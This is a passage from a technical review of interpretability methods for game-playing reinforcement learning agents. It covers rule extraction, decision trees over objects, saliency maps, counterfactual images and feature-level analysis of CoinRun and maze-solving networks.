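| Pong | All | 2 | 17.4 | 4.8 | 16.8 | −7.6 |
| Pong | All | 1 | 17.0 | −15.8 | 5.4 | −3.2 |
| Boxing | Selected | 2 | 78.8 | 67.2 | 39.8 | 37.8 |
| Boxing | Selected | 1 | 47.4 | 46.0 | 38.4 | 38.2 |
| Boxing | All | 2 | 93.0 | 91.2 | 65.0 | 51.8 |
| Boxing | All | 1 | 97.0 | 77.4 | 56.8 | 9.2 |

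The best Pong rules came from the selected relations and two hidden layers. Object detection lowered the networks' score by 2.2 points, from 19.0 to 16.8, and rule extraction lowered it by another 2.4, to 14.4. An image-based network scored 16.4 and a human player 9.3.

In Boxing, the best rules on detected objects used all the relations and two hidden layers. Detection lowered the score by 28.0 points and extraction by another 13.2, so detection accounted for about two-thirds of the loss. The rules scored 51.8, above the human score of 4.3 but below the 90.3 of an image-based network. On true objects, extraction lowered the score by only 1.8 points, so detection errors seem to have made the policy harder to express as rules, as well as making it play worse.

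Surprisingly, detection lowered performance much more in Boxing, where the detector was more accurate. One possible reason is that a detection counts as correct if its centre is close enough to the object's. An error of a few pixels may matter more for landing a punch than for returning a ball.

Extraction sometimes failed even when detection was perfect. With all the relations and one hidden layer, the Pong network scored 17.0 on true objects, but the rules extracted from it scored −15.8, not far above random play at −20.7. On detected objects, three of the four Pong rule sets scored below zero, so they lost on average. Grandien and colleagues collected examples only from the network's play, so the rules may have drifted into situations that the examples didn't cover. DAgger would also have collected examples from the rules' own play.

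Selecting the relations by hand made extraction much more reliable. In both Pong and Boxing, the average score gap between network and rules over four comparisons fell from about 20 points to under 4. But in Boxing the selection also lowered every network's score, in one case from 97.0 to 47.4. Having fewer relations made the policies easier to write as rules, partly because some of the relations left out were ones a good policy needed.

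These figures are uncertain, since each comes from one training run and five test games. The best Pong rules and their network differ by 2.4 points, which is about one standard deviation. The image-based scores come from Delfosse and colleagues, who trained for 20 million frames instead of 10 million.

### Could anyone read the rules?

The scores were good, but Grandien and colleagues acknowledge that their rule sets lack interpretability because there are too many rules, the conditions are long and complex, and several rules with conflicting actions can apply to the same frame.

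Conflicts between rules make DINSA's moves hard to predict even if each rule is short. When several rules match a frame, DINSA follows the one with the highest confidence. A reader who finds a matching rule that gives "up" with a confidence of 0.8 still has to check every rule that could outrank it, because another matching rule may give "down" with a confidence of 0.9. A decision tree doesn't have this problem, since exactly one path applies to any frame.

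Shorter rule sets may be possible, since Grandien and colleagues used ECLAIRE's default settings. They suggest adjusting these or trying other extraction methods. One candidate is CGX, which produced much smaller rule sets than ECLAIRE on tables of named measurements.

Even a short rule set from DINSA would describe only the small network trained on relations. DINSA does not use the image-based network that scored 16.4 on Pong. Like SCoBots, it builds a new agent and explains that agent instead. Rules explain an existing image-based network only if they predict what that network does.

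### Fitting a tree over objects to an existing network

Sieusahai and Guzdial tried this approach on Rainbow, an agent that combines several improvements to the standard Atari network. Rainbow played from the screen, while they separately converted each frame into sprites, the small pictures that make up a game's graphics. They then trained a decision tree to predict Rainbow's action from the position and velocity of each sprite.

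Their detector needs no training. It treats the most common colour in the frame as background and groups neighbouring pixels of the same colour into sprites. This works well for plain shapes but can produce strange objects. In Breakout, the ball and paddle have the same colour, so when they touch, the detector treats them as a single new sprite. In Boxing, the moving arms produce a series of different sprites.

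The table shows how often the tree agreed with Rainbow on some of the 13 games. In the version with random repeats, the game repeated the previous action a quarter of the time instead of using the agent's choice, which made the games more varied. The last column comes from a separate test, described below.

| Game | Agreement | Agreement with random repeats | Rainbow's action changed |
|---|---|---|---|
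| Ms. Pac-Man | 98.0% | 88.7% | 94.6% |
| Asterix | 95.7% | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Seaquest | 93.2% | 66.2% | 76.8% |
| Breakout | 92.3% | 85.6% | 92.5% |
| Pong | 90.3% | 82.4% | 92.8% |
| Space Invaders | 78.9% | 78.0% | 70.0% |
| Boxing | 74.1% | 77.6% | 86.0% |

The figures with random repeats are probably more informative. Without random repeats, the recorded games differ only in how many steps the agent waits at the start, so one game may largely repeat another. On games outside the training data, agreement in Boxing fell to 58.0%. Sieusahai and Guzdial attribute this to the lack of features relating objects to each other, which fits the finding that SCoBots' trees need relations.

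A tree can agree with the network without using the same objects, so Sieusahai and Guzdial tested whether the same objects mattered to both. They ranked the sprites by Shapley value, which measures how much a feature shifts a prediction, averaged over different combinations of the other features. For the top 10% of sprites, they replaced positions and velocities with values from other frames and kept the replacement that most changed the prediction of a surrogate made of 100 trees. They then gave the altered situation to Rainbow, which changed its action in 72% of cases on average.

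This is better evidence than agreement on ordinary frames, because it tests what happens when the objects change. But the experiment didn't also move sprites that were unimportant to the trees' decisions, for comparison. Rainbow may change its action after almost any large alteration to the screen. If so, the 72% figure would be weak evidence that these particular sprites matter to it.

It is also unclear how readable the trees are. Sieusahai and Guzdial used the default settings of a standard software library, which set no limit on a tree's depth, and displayed only the top three levels of the Breakout tree. They didn't test whether people could understand the trees or measure how well the trees would play.

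### When the features have no names

In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) also explain trained image-based policies, but without detecting objects. A convolutional network in each policy reduces the screen to 16 numbers, and the rules test these numbers. The original SILVER worked only on tasks with a few named inputs and two actions, such as CartPole.

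The new version computes the Shapley value of each of the 16 features in many frames and clusters the results into as many groups as there are actions. For each pair of groups, it finds a point about equally far from both centres and traces it back to the corresponding features. It then labels those features with the action the policy outputs for them, and fits a decision tree to the labelled examples. Each pair of groups gives one example, so Ms. Pac-Man, with nine actions, has just 36, and Road Runner, with 18 actions, has 153.

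These small training sets were sometimes enough for good scores. On Ms. Pac-Man, a tree fitted to a PPO policy slightly outperformed the policy. But high fidelity and high return often didn't occur together. One tree for Road Runner scored higher than its network but chose the same action only 54.7% of the time, so it can't explain well how that network plays. On Ms. Pac-Man, a logistic regression model agreed with its network 82.9% of the time but played poorly.

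The rules are also hard to interpret. In one worked example, the tree chooses action 7 when feature 12 is at most 14,173.283, feature 4 is at most 2,304.729 and feature 2 is at most 6,694.608. Qian and colleagues asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning to work out which action the tree would choose. A participant could answer every question correctly by comparing numbers, without knowing what any feature represents. Qian and colleagues list this lack of meaning as a limitation.

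Bekkemoen and Langseth's concept-based method also explains an existing policy, since it uses distillation. Using concepts avoids the problem of unnamed features, but someone still has to show that the original network relies on those concepts.

### Equations that learn alongside a network

*End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces INSIGHT, which trains a new agent whose policy is a set of equations over object coordinates. INSIGHT scores much higher than DINSA from detected objects.

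To build a detector, Luo and colleagues recorded about 10,000 frames from trained agents. One large vision model, FastSAM, outlined the objects every ten frames, and another, DeAOT, tracked them in between. A small convolutional network then learned to predict where each object was, how big it was and whether it was visible. Together, this network and the policy process a frame in 2 milliseconds, compared with 50 milliseconds for an agent that uses SPACE.

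A neural policy then learns to play the game from the detector's hidden units, while the equations learn to imitate it from the coordinates alone. A penalty on the number of terms keeps the equations short. Training on the reward also adjusts the detector, so it can learn to give more weight to objects that matter for the score.

| Game | Image-based network | Network on coordinates | INSIGHT's equations |
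|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.4 | 19.8 | 20.9 |
| Beam Rider | 3,868 | 1,614 | 3,828 |
| Space Invaders | 1,185 | 718 | 1,233 |
| Seaquest | 1,805 | 1,411 | 2,666 |
| Breakout | 260 | 357 | 410 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,737 | 2,257 | 3,043 |

A network trained only on coordinates did worse than the image-based network on six of the nine games tested. Luo and colleagues conclude that coordinates are not expressive enough for learning a policy by trial and error. Yet the equations also use only coordinates, and they roughly matched or outperformed the image-based network. In Beam Rider, coordinates seem to be enough to express a good policy but not to learn one. This favours training a network first and then extracting a readable policy from it.

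In all five games that Luo and colleagues highlight, agents scored higher when the reward was used to adjust the detector than when the detector stayed fixed. Adjusting the detector this way risks making a number labelled "ball height" encode something else that helps the agent. In these games, though, the positions of the objects the policy used became more accurate. In Pong, for instance, the average position error fell from 3.1% to 1.3% of the screen. But in Freeway it was still 14.8%, so a reader who takes "the position of this car" literally could be misled.

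The equations multiply, square and cube coordinates, which makes them hard to follow, so Luo and colleagues asked GPT-4 to explain them in words. Its explanations identified the most influential variables in a Pong policy but contained mistakes. One explanation described how the paddle's movement affected the choice of "up", although the equations didn't clearly support this. Luo and colleagues left quantitative evaluation of the explanations to future work.

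### What a chosen vocabulary can hide

One of these explanations showed that INSIGHT's Pong agent reacted more to the opponent's paddle than to the ball. Delfosse and colleagues had found the same pattern. Without human guidance, their tree based its moves on the vertical distance between the two paddles and made little use of the ball. This happens because the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball with a small delay, so their heights have a correlation above 99%. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle a more reliable guide.

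Any method that supplies the vocabulary in advance may produce rules that use concepts the network doesn't, and the discovery gives a concrete example. If an image-based network follows the opponent's paddle, a rule about the ball and the player's own paddle could still match the network's actions on nearly every ordinary frame.

Adding the opponent's paddle to the vocabulary wouldn't fully solve the problem. The ball and the opponent's paddle predict each other so well that a tree could use either one with almost the same fidelity. Finding out which one the network relies on requires breaking the correlation between them.

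Delfosse and colleagues tested agents trained on normal Pong on a version in which the opponent was invisible but kept playing. Scores fell to about the level of random play for both object-based agents and image-based networks. An image-based network might also fail because it had never seen a screen without an opponent, so a second version kept the opponent visible but stopped it after it returned the ball. Importance maps for the image-based networks had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which seemed to show sensible play. The researchers take the results on both versions as evidence against those maps.

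This approach could be useful more generally. Inspecting a readable agent gave a hypothesis about what an image-based one might be relying on, and changing the game tested it. The tree wasn't a faithful copy of the image-based network, but this didn't matter because the evidence came from the modified game.

### Correcting the agent instead of explaining the network

Supporters of concept bottlenecks answer the objection differently. They argue that nothing outside the named quantities can influence the agent's actions, and that people can remove any quantity it shouldn't use. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent's paddle from the list of objects and retrained the agent, it could play both normal Pong and the version with an invisible opponent.

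They also used the relations to change what agents aim for. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue a young kangaroo, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, so agents tended to stay there and punch. With an extra reward based on the distance to the young kangaroo, the agent completed the level. In Skiing, extra rewards for speed and for approaching the flags brought the agent up to human scores, whereas image-based networks without these rewards did worse than random play.

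These are good reasons to build an agent with a bottleneck, but they don't help someone who needs to understand an image-based policy that is already in use. The argument also assumes that the quantities mean what their names suggest. SCoBots make this easier to check by training the detector separately from the policy, so the reward can't change what a coordinate represents. DINSA's Boxing results show the drawback of that separation, since the policy had to work with the detector's errors.

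A list of objects can also leave out important parts of a game. Delfosse and colleagues give the example of Ms. Pac-Man, where the player has to navigate a maze. INSIGHT still scored well on that game using coordinates, and Sieusahai and Guzdial's tree agreed with Rainbow on 98% of frames. If the maze stays the same, a policy can learn its walls as thresholds on the player's position. A reader would then see a condition such as "the player is more than 60 pixels from the left", with no indication that a wall is there.

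Models trained on both images and text could supply a richer vocabulary without a person defining it for each game. *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) takes this approach, and Qian and colleagues plan to use such models to replace their 16 unnamed features. This vocabulary could still omit whatever the network relies on, as a human-defined one could in Pong. In either case, a sensible test would be to change the named object on the screen and check whether the network's action changes.

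## Do saliency maps and counterfactual images explain what an image-based policy does?

Saliency maps and counterfactual images work with the image itself, so no one has to choose what a rule's conditions can refer to. A saliency map marks the regions of a frame that most affect the network's output. A counterfactual image is a frame changed just enough that the network would choose a different action. Researchers can make both for an existing policy network without training a new agent.

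Researchers still use saliency maps on Atari agents, but more cautiously than before. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) combines the maps with behavioural tests, because the maps alone can't show whether a policy uses the features they highlight. This caution comes partly from how the maps are made and partly from a set of experiments from 2019.

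### Maps from gradients

A gradient measures how much an output changes when an input changes by a tiny amount. Grad-CAM, a method from image classification, takes gradients at the last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels. Weitkamp, van der Pol and Akata, in *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games*, applied it to agents that played Pong, BeamRider and Seaquest. For an action $a$, the method first gives each filter $k$ a weight:

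$$w_k = \operatorname{mean}_{i,j}\left[\frac{\partial q_a}{\partial F_k(i,j)}\right]$$

Here $q_a$ is the network's score for the action before the softmax, and $F_k(i,j)$ is the filter's output at row $i$ and column $j$. The weight is the gradient averaged over all positions. The method then adds up the feature maps $F_k$ with these weights:

$$G_a = \mathrm{ELU}\Big(\sum_k w_k F_k\Big)$$

The ELU function leaves positive numbers unchanged and maps negative ones to between −1 and 0. Stretching the result to the size of the frame gives a heatmap.

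In Seaquest, a submarine has to surface before it runs out of oxygen, which the agent never learned to do. The saliency map showed no strong response at the oxygen bar in the frames before the agent died. In BeamRider, the map highlighted the agent's remaining torpedoes even when the chosen action didn't fire one.

Averaging the gradients over positions can hide an object that a policy depends on. Suppose a filter detects the ball in Pong, and its effect on the score for "up" is +3 in the top row of a 7×7 feature map, +2 in the next row, and so on down to −3 at the bottom. The average is zero, so the filter gets no weight and the ball doesn't appear on the saliency map, although the ball's height determines the action. Real gradients seldom cancel exactly, but the average still hides how a filter's effect varies with position.

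### Maps from blurring

The other common approach changes part of the frame and measures what happens to the output. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blur one small region at a time:

$$\Phi(I_t,i,j) = I_t \odot (1-M) + A \odot M$$

where $I_t$ is the current frame, $A$ is a blurred copy of it, and $\odot$ multiplies the images pixel by pixel. The mask $M$ is close to 1 at the point $(i,j)$ and fades to 0 around it. If the ball is at that point, the blur makes its position less certain. The brightness of the map there is

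$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I') \rVert^2$$

where $\pi_u$ is the list of action scores before the softmax, and $I$ and $I'$ are the inputs without and with the blur. Greydanus and colleagues blurred every fifth pixel in each direction, so a map of an 80×80 frame takes 256 extra runs of the network. A second map, for the network's estimate of future reward, uses the same procedure.

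"Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents" tested its saliency maps on agents with a known flaw. These agents were trained to predict an expert agent's moves from frames with "hint pixels" at the top that encoded the correct prediction. Control agents were trained with random hint pixels, so they had to use the rest of the frame. In all three games tested, the maps clearly distinguished the two kinds of agent, which could not be told apart by watching them play. This is good evidence that the maps can find a region that an agent relies on.

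The maps also helped people, though the effect was smaller. Of 31 students who watched both agents play Breakout, 35.5% said the control agent had the more robust strategy before they saw the maps, and 58.1% said so afterward.

### What a rule would add

Even a perfect saliency map would leave much of the policy unexplained. A Pong policy that moves up when the ball is higher than the paddle could produce the same map as one that moves down, because both depend on the ball and the paddle. Squaring the difference in the scores also removes its sign, so the map doesn't show whether blurring the ball made "up" more or less likely.

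A saliency map shows which parts of a single frame the policy's output is sensitive to, under one kind of change. A rule states a condition and an action, and applies to every frame that meets the condition. People reading a saliency map have to supply that condition themselves, as they do with attention maps. For example, Greydanus and colleagues saw little attention to the ball in their Pong maps while the agent lined up a winning shot. They concluded that the agent had learned a fixed sequence of moves that exploited a predictable opponent, which is plausible, but other explanations could fit the same maps.

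### Testing the explanations

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how often researchers check their interpretations of saliency maps. They found 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence for a total of 46 claims about agents. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

They then tested three hypotheses of their own, formed by watching saliency maps of agents playing Breakout and Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The agents used the same convolutional design as the standard Atari network. The games ran in ToyBox, a set of rewritten Atari games that lets researchers move objects directly, so the game's own code drew every altered frame. The game could not produce a blurred patch, however, so the network's response to one may reveal little about how it behaves in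 ordinary play.

| Hypothesis | Change to the game | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Breakout agent recognises a partly finished tunnel through the bricks and aims at it | Shift the bricks sideways, and in some tests the ball and paddle too | The tunnel became less salient further left and more salient further right |
| The Amidar agent uses the displayed score to guide its route | Reset, randomise, freeze or count down the score | Rewards fell by different amounts, but the maps hardly changed |
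| The Amidar agent notices nearby enemies and avoids them | Move enemies closer or further away | Distance had almost no effect on saliency |

The tests gave none of the three hypotheses the support that the maps had seemed to offer. In the enemy test, during ordinary play, one of the five enemies was somewhat more salient when it was close, with a correlation of −0.275 between distance and saliency. When Atrey and colleagues moved that enemy themselves, the correlation was −0.028. They repeated the tests with gradient, blur and object-based maps, and concluded that saliency maps are an exploratory tool and not an explanatory one.

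The score test supports the maps more than this conclusion suggests. The maps highlighted the score, and changing the score affected how well the agent played, so the highlighted area was relevant. But the maps didn't show how the agent used it. Changes in saliency were at most weakly correlated with changes in reward (0.041 to 0.274).

The Breakout and enemy tests also measured saliency instead of behaviour. They show that a bright tunnel on a saliency map is poor evidence that the agent is aiming at it, but the agent might still aim at tunnels. Researchers could test this by moving the tunnel and recording where the agent sends the ball. Three hypotheses in two games are also too few to establish how often such explanations fail in general.

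Saliency maps can still be useful for exploration. Greydanus and colleagues noticed from the maps that their weak Ms. Pac-Man agents weren't tracking the ghosts. This led them to check the reward function, where they could verify that an agent lost nothing when a ghost caught it.

### Maps for one action

Some of the objections concern the formula. Greydanus and colleagues' score adds up changes across all actions, so it can highlight objects that have nothing to do with the chosen one. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, proposed SARFA, which focuses on the chosen action $\hat a$. It first turns the action values into proportions with a softmax and measures how far the chosen action's share falls:

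$$\Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a)$$

where $s$ is the original state and $s'$ the altered one. It then compares the remaining actions' shares among themselves before and after the change. If $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, the final score is

$$S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}, \qquad K = \frac{1}{1+D}$$

Suppose the network gives three actions values of 2, 1 and 0 and takes the first. Blurring three different regions might have these effects:

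| Effect of the blur | New values | Greydanus and colleagues' score | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All actions get worse equally | 1, 0, −1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Only the chosen action gets worse | 1, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.39 |
| The third action gets better | 2, 1, 2 | 2.0 | 0.36 |

The first region has no effect on which action is best, yet the older formula makes it three times as bright as the second. SARFA removes the first region from the map. SARFA is also meant to dim the third region, because the chosen action's value didn't change there, but in this example it barely does.

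Puri and colleagues had 40 chess players solve puzzles with or without a map of the pieces that mattered to a chess program's move. The players solved 72.4% of the puzzles with SARFA's maps, 56.7% with no map and 40.8% with maps from the older formula, so a bad map can be worse than none. But the players only had to find good moves, so the test didn't measure whether the maps helped them predict what the program would do. For Atari, Puri and colleagues compared the maps only by showing example frames.

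Huber, Limmer and André (2021) tested saliency maps more systematically in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, using 1,000 frames from each of four games. They first replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. A map that depends on what the network learned should then change a great deal. Greydanus and colleagues' maps changed little when only the output layer was random, although that layer determines the action. Measuring the effect on the chosen action alone largely fixed this.

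A second test started with a frame of black pixels or random noise and restored the original pixels, brightest on the saliency map first. If the map is faithful, the network's output for its original action should recover quickly. With black pixels, SARFA did best on three of the four games. With random noise, it did worse than a randomly generated map on all four. Using noise to make the SARFA maps improved the noise results but lowered the black-pixel results to about the level of random maps.

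A map's accuracy therefore depends on the kind of change used to make it, and no method did well on every measure. SARFA better identifies which regions matter for a given action, but it doesn't resolve Atrey and colleagues' main objection, because people still have to guess how the agent uses those regions.

### Maps as measurements

Beylier and colleagues try to make this guesswork more systematic. They add up the saliency over each object's pixels, such as those of the ball or the paddle, and average the totals over a fixed set of 50 frames. This gives a short list of numbers instead of a series of heatmaps. Since the frames don't change during training, any change in the numbers must come from the network's weights and not from an object's size or colour.

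They compare these profiles across four training algorithms, several reward functions and different kinds of sensory input. They repeat key results with other saliency methods and check them against behaviour, for instance by changing the colours of the bricks in Breakout. They report that differences in the profiles corresponded to measurable differences in behaviour, and that the profiles revealed unintended strategies and reliance on redundant inputs that scores alone didn't show.

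This is a reasonable response to the 2019 criticism, but it again requires a vocabulary, which ordinary saliency maps don't need. Someone has to decide which objects to include and label their pixels. The method also measures how much an object matters, but doesn't show what the agent does when the object moves.

### Frames in which the agent would act differently

A counterfactual image comes closer than a saliency map to the condition of a rule. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from Q\*bert, a game in which a character changes the colour of cubes by hopping on them. If the frame is altered to show the cube to the upper right as already visited, the agent would hop to the upper left instead. This suggests that the agent looks for unvisited cubes.

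The method works as follows:

1. An encoder compresses the frame to 16 numbers. Its training penalises any information that would help predict the agent's action.
2. A generator learns to redraw the frame from these 16 numbers and the agent's action probabilities. It has to use the probabilities to work out the missing details.
3. A second autoencoder compresses the agent's last hidden layer from 256 numbers to 128. In this smaller space, a search finds a point close to the original at which the agent would prefer a different action.
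4. The generator redraws the frame with the action probabilities from that point.

The search in step 3 approximately solves

$$\min_{z^*}\ \lVert E_w(A(s)) - z^* \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_a \pi(D_w(z^*),a) = a'$$

where $A(s)$ is the agent's hidden layer, $E_w$ and $D_w$ compress and restore it, $\pi$ is the agent's output layer and $a'$ is the other action.

The condition applies to the hidden layer, not the generated frame, so it doesn't guarantee that the agent would take action $a'$ if it saw that frame. The generator also receives only the action probabilities, not the hidden layer itself, so it draws whatever usually accompanies those probabilities, which may include objects the agent ignores. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so the generator would probably move both, and the altered frame couldn't show which one the agent relies on.

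### Did the images help people?

Olson and colleagues asked 60 people without machine learning expertise to tell a flawed Space Invaders agent from a normal one. The flawed agent's input did not show its own ship, but it scored about as well as the normal agent. Participants watched a video of each agent, then studied ten frames per agent. Half saw generated counterfactuals for these frames, while the other half saw the most similar real frames, drawn from 25 million, in which the agent had taken a different action.

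| | Generated frames | Real frames |
|---|---|---|
| Found the flawed agent from the video alone | 57% | 63% |
| Found it after the explanations | 90% | 47% |
| Also identified what it couldn't see | 60% | 17% |

The real frames often differed greatly from the original, with many enemies added or removed, and participants found them confusing. The drop from 63% to 47% wasn't statistically significant, but the real frames didn't help much.

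The result for generated frames is strong, but the images may not fully account for it. Participants also saw the original frame with the changes highlighted, and the most common answer was that they had relied mostly on the highlights. A chart of their own earlier answers also helped. The researchers used a different setting for the flawed agent to make the changes in its images more visible, which might have made the two agents easier to tell apart.

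Generated frames can also show situations the game could never produce. One Seaquest image contained two submarines, although the game only ever has one. Small objects such as bullets sometimes disappeared, which would be a serious problem in Pong, where the ball is tiny. In a separate study, 30 people rated the realism of Space Invaders frames from 1 to 6. Real frames averaged 4.97 and generated ones 4.00. Olson and colleagues' user study supports their argument that imperfect images can be useful, but an agent's response to two submarines doesn't explain anything it does in a real game.

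Even a realistic counterfactual image gives only one example on each side of a decision. Suppose the paddle in Pong is in row 42 and the ball is in row 40, and the agent moves up. When the image is altered to put the ball in row 42, the agent stays still. The agent might be comparing the ball's position with the paddle's, or it might move up whenever the ball is above row 42. Another pair of frames with the paddle elsewhere would distinguish these two rules, but someone has to think of both rules and choose the frames.

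### Counterfactuals since 2021

Later methods generate the frames differently. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes GANterfactual-RL, which treats frames that lead to different actions as different styles of image and translates a frame from one style to another. The method needs no access to the network's hidden layers.

A user study in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) tested a system that responded when a person expected a different action by generating an earlier state that would have led the agent to take it. Seeing these states significantly improved people's ability to identify what in the environment had caused the agent to fail. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes another study, which used videos to compare an agent's chosen action with alternatives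 in a driving task. Videos can show the consequences of an action, which Olson and colleagues' single frames don't.

There is less research on counterfactuals for agents than for classifiers. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have so far applied counterfactuals to agents only in simplified environments such as grid worlds and Atari games. More realistic scenes would be harder to generate convincingly, and Olson and colleagues expected image quality to depend on the amount of training data.

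## What has been learned by studying a policy network's internal features directly?

Saliency maps and counterfactual images show how a policy responds when the screen changes, but not what happens inside the network. Decompositional rule extraction and mechanistic interpretability both examine the network's inner parts. The first produces IF-THEN rules, while the second looks for features, meaning patterns of activation that stand for something recognisable, and for the weights that connect them. Sawant and Krejčí describe a cycle of breaking the network into parts, guessing what each part does and testing the guess, for example by changing activations while the network runs.

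For agents that play games, the most detailed results come from CoinRun, a maze game and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

### Objects inside a CoinRun network

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied a network that plays CoinRun, a side-scrolling game in which the agent must dodge enemies, saws and lava to reach a coin at the end of a randomly generated level. The network receives a single 64×64 colour image, with the agent's velocity shown in one corner as two grey squares. It outputs probabilities for nine actions and a value, which is roughly the probability of finishing the level. If each convolution keeps the size of its input, the network has about 360,000 weights, a fifth as many as the standard Atari network.

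The features came from the third of five convolutional layers, which has 32 channels (another name for feature maps):

1. Run a few thousand frames through the network and record the layer's activations.
2. Calculate how much each activation contributes to the value. This is its attribution.
3. Compress the 32 channels into a few features, each a weighted sum of channels.
4. Label each feature by looking at the parts of the screen where it responds most strongly.

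Step 2 uses a method called integrated gradients. If $a$ is the list of activations and $F$ computes the value from them, the attributions are

$$a \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha a)\, d\alpha$$

The integral accounts for how a gradient can change as the activations grow. Suppose $F = a_1 a_2$, with activations of 2 and 3, so $F = 6$. Multiplying each activation by its gradient gives 6 for each, a total of 12. The integral gives 3 for each, which adds up to the actual value of 6. In general, the attributions add up to the difference between the value of $F$ and its value when every activation is zero.

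Step 3 uses non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of numbers as the sum of a few patterns that can't cancel each other out. Here the table has a row for each position in each frame and a column for each channel. Most of the resulting features were close to single channels, so concepts in this layer were rarely spread across many units.

In one frame, the main features responded to saws, coins, enemies moving left, and the agent or enemies moving right. A saliency map would only mark the area around a saw as important. This method also shows that the saw feature is active there and that it lowers the value. The labels are incomplete, since the coin feature also responded to the velocity square when the agent was moving right at full speed.

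The features helped explain some of the network's errors. The agent failed about one level in 200. In one failure, a moving enemy briefly hid a saw, and the agent, which has no memory, drifted into the saw's path. In another case, the value rose from 95% to 98% for a single frame because the coin feature responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background. In a third, the value fell from 94% to 85% when the saw feature responded to the crouching agent. Because Hilton and colleagues picked these examples by hand, these examples don't show how many errors the features can explain.

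### Blinding the agent to one kind of object

The weight edits are stronger evidence. To blind the agent to a feature with direction $v$, Hilton and colleagues multiplied the next layer's weights by

$$P = I - \frac{vv^{\mathsf T}}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

which removes $v$ from everything that layer receives. Because the features were close to single channels, this is nearly the same as cutting one channel's outgoing connections. They then ran each network on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused the failures:

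| Network | Saws | Enemies moving left | Enemies moving right | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blinded to saws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

Both edits had the predicted effect and few others. The second edit also caused some failures with enemies moving right, which may be because enemies can turn around.

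The edit made the network only partly blind to saws. When Hilton and colleagues made the saws invisible in the game itself, the original network hit them in 32.20% of levels. By that standard, the edit achieved about 39% of full blindness. Repeating the edit raised this to no more than about 50% without harming other abilities, so the network must have other ways of detecting saws.

Attribution can also be ambiguous when two objects usually appear together. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of a CoinRun level. A network could raise its value estimate by 1% for each, or raise it by 3% for the coin and lower it by 1% for the wall, with much the same result. The difference matters because later tests with the coin in unusual places indicated that a CoinRun agent is better described as heading for the end of the level than for the coin.

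### Do readable features need varied levels?

Hilton and colleagues found the other layers much harder to interpret. The earlier ones seemed to rely on memorised colour patterns, and the later ones on mixtures of objects. The readable layer located objects, whose arrangement the game's level generator randomises. This led them to propose the diversity hypothesis, which holds that a network usually develops readable features at a given level of abstraction if and only if its training data varies enough at that level. A network trained on only a few game levels can memorise them, so it gains little from features that work on other levels.

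To test this, they trained networks on different numbers of levels, two networks for each number. Two researchers then independently judged whether eight features from each network were interpretable. The table averages the results:

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
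| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The trend is clear, but individual ratings are noisy, ranging from 4% to 53% for networks trained on 100 levels. The raters could sometimes guess the number of levels from the smoothness of the value graph, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues considered the hypothesis highly unproven.

If this hypothesis is right, the standard Atari network's features might be hard to read because of how the network was trained, which a better extraction algorithm couldn't fix. Many Atari games start from the same screen every time, and Sieusahai and Guzdial's recordings differed only in how long the agent waited at the start.

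### Redirecting an agent in a maze

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a larger network, with 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, that also receives a 64×64 colour image. During training, the agent's goal, a piece of cheese, was always in the top right 5×5 squares of a randomly generated maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right corner.

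Part of this behaviour was predictable without looking inside the network. Three distances between the cheese, the corner and the square where the two routes divide predicted the agent's choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always predicting "cheese".

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid. Mini and colleagues compared these grids across mazes with the cheese in different places and found 11 channels that tracked its position. They then replaced the activations in these channels with those from another maze. The agent's preferred action at the dividing square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the cheese's position, but they also carry some other information.

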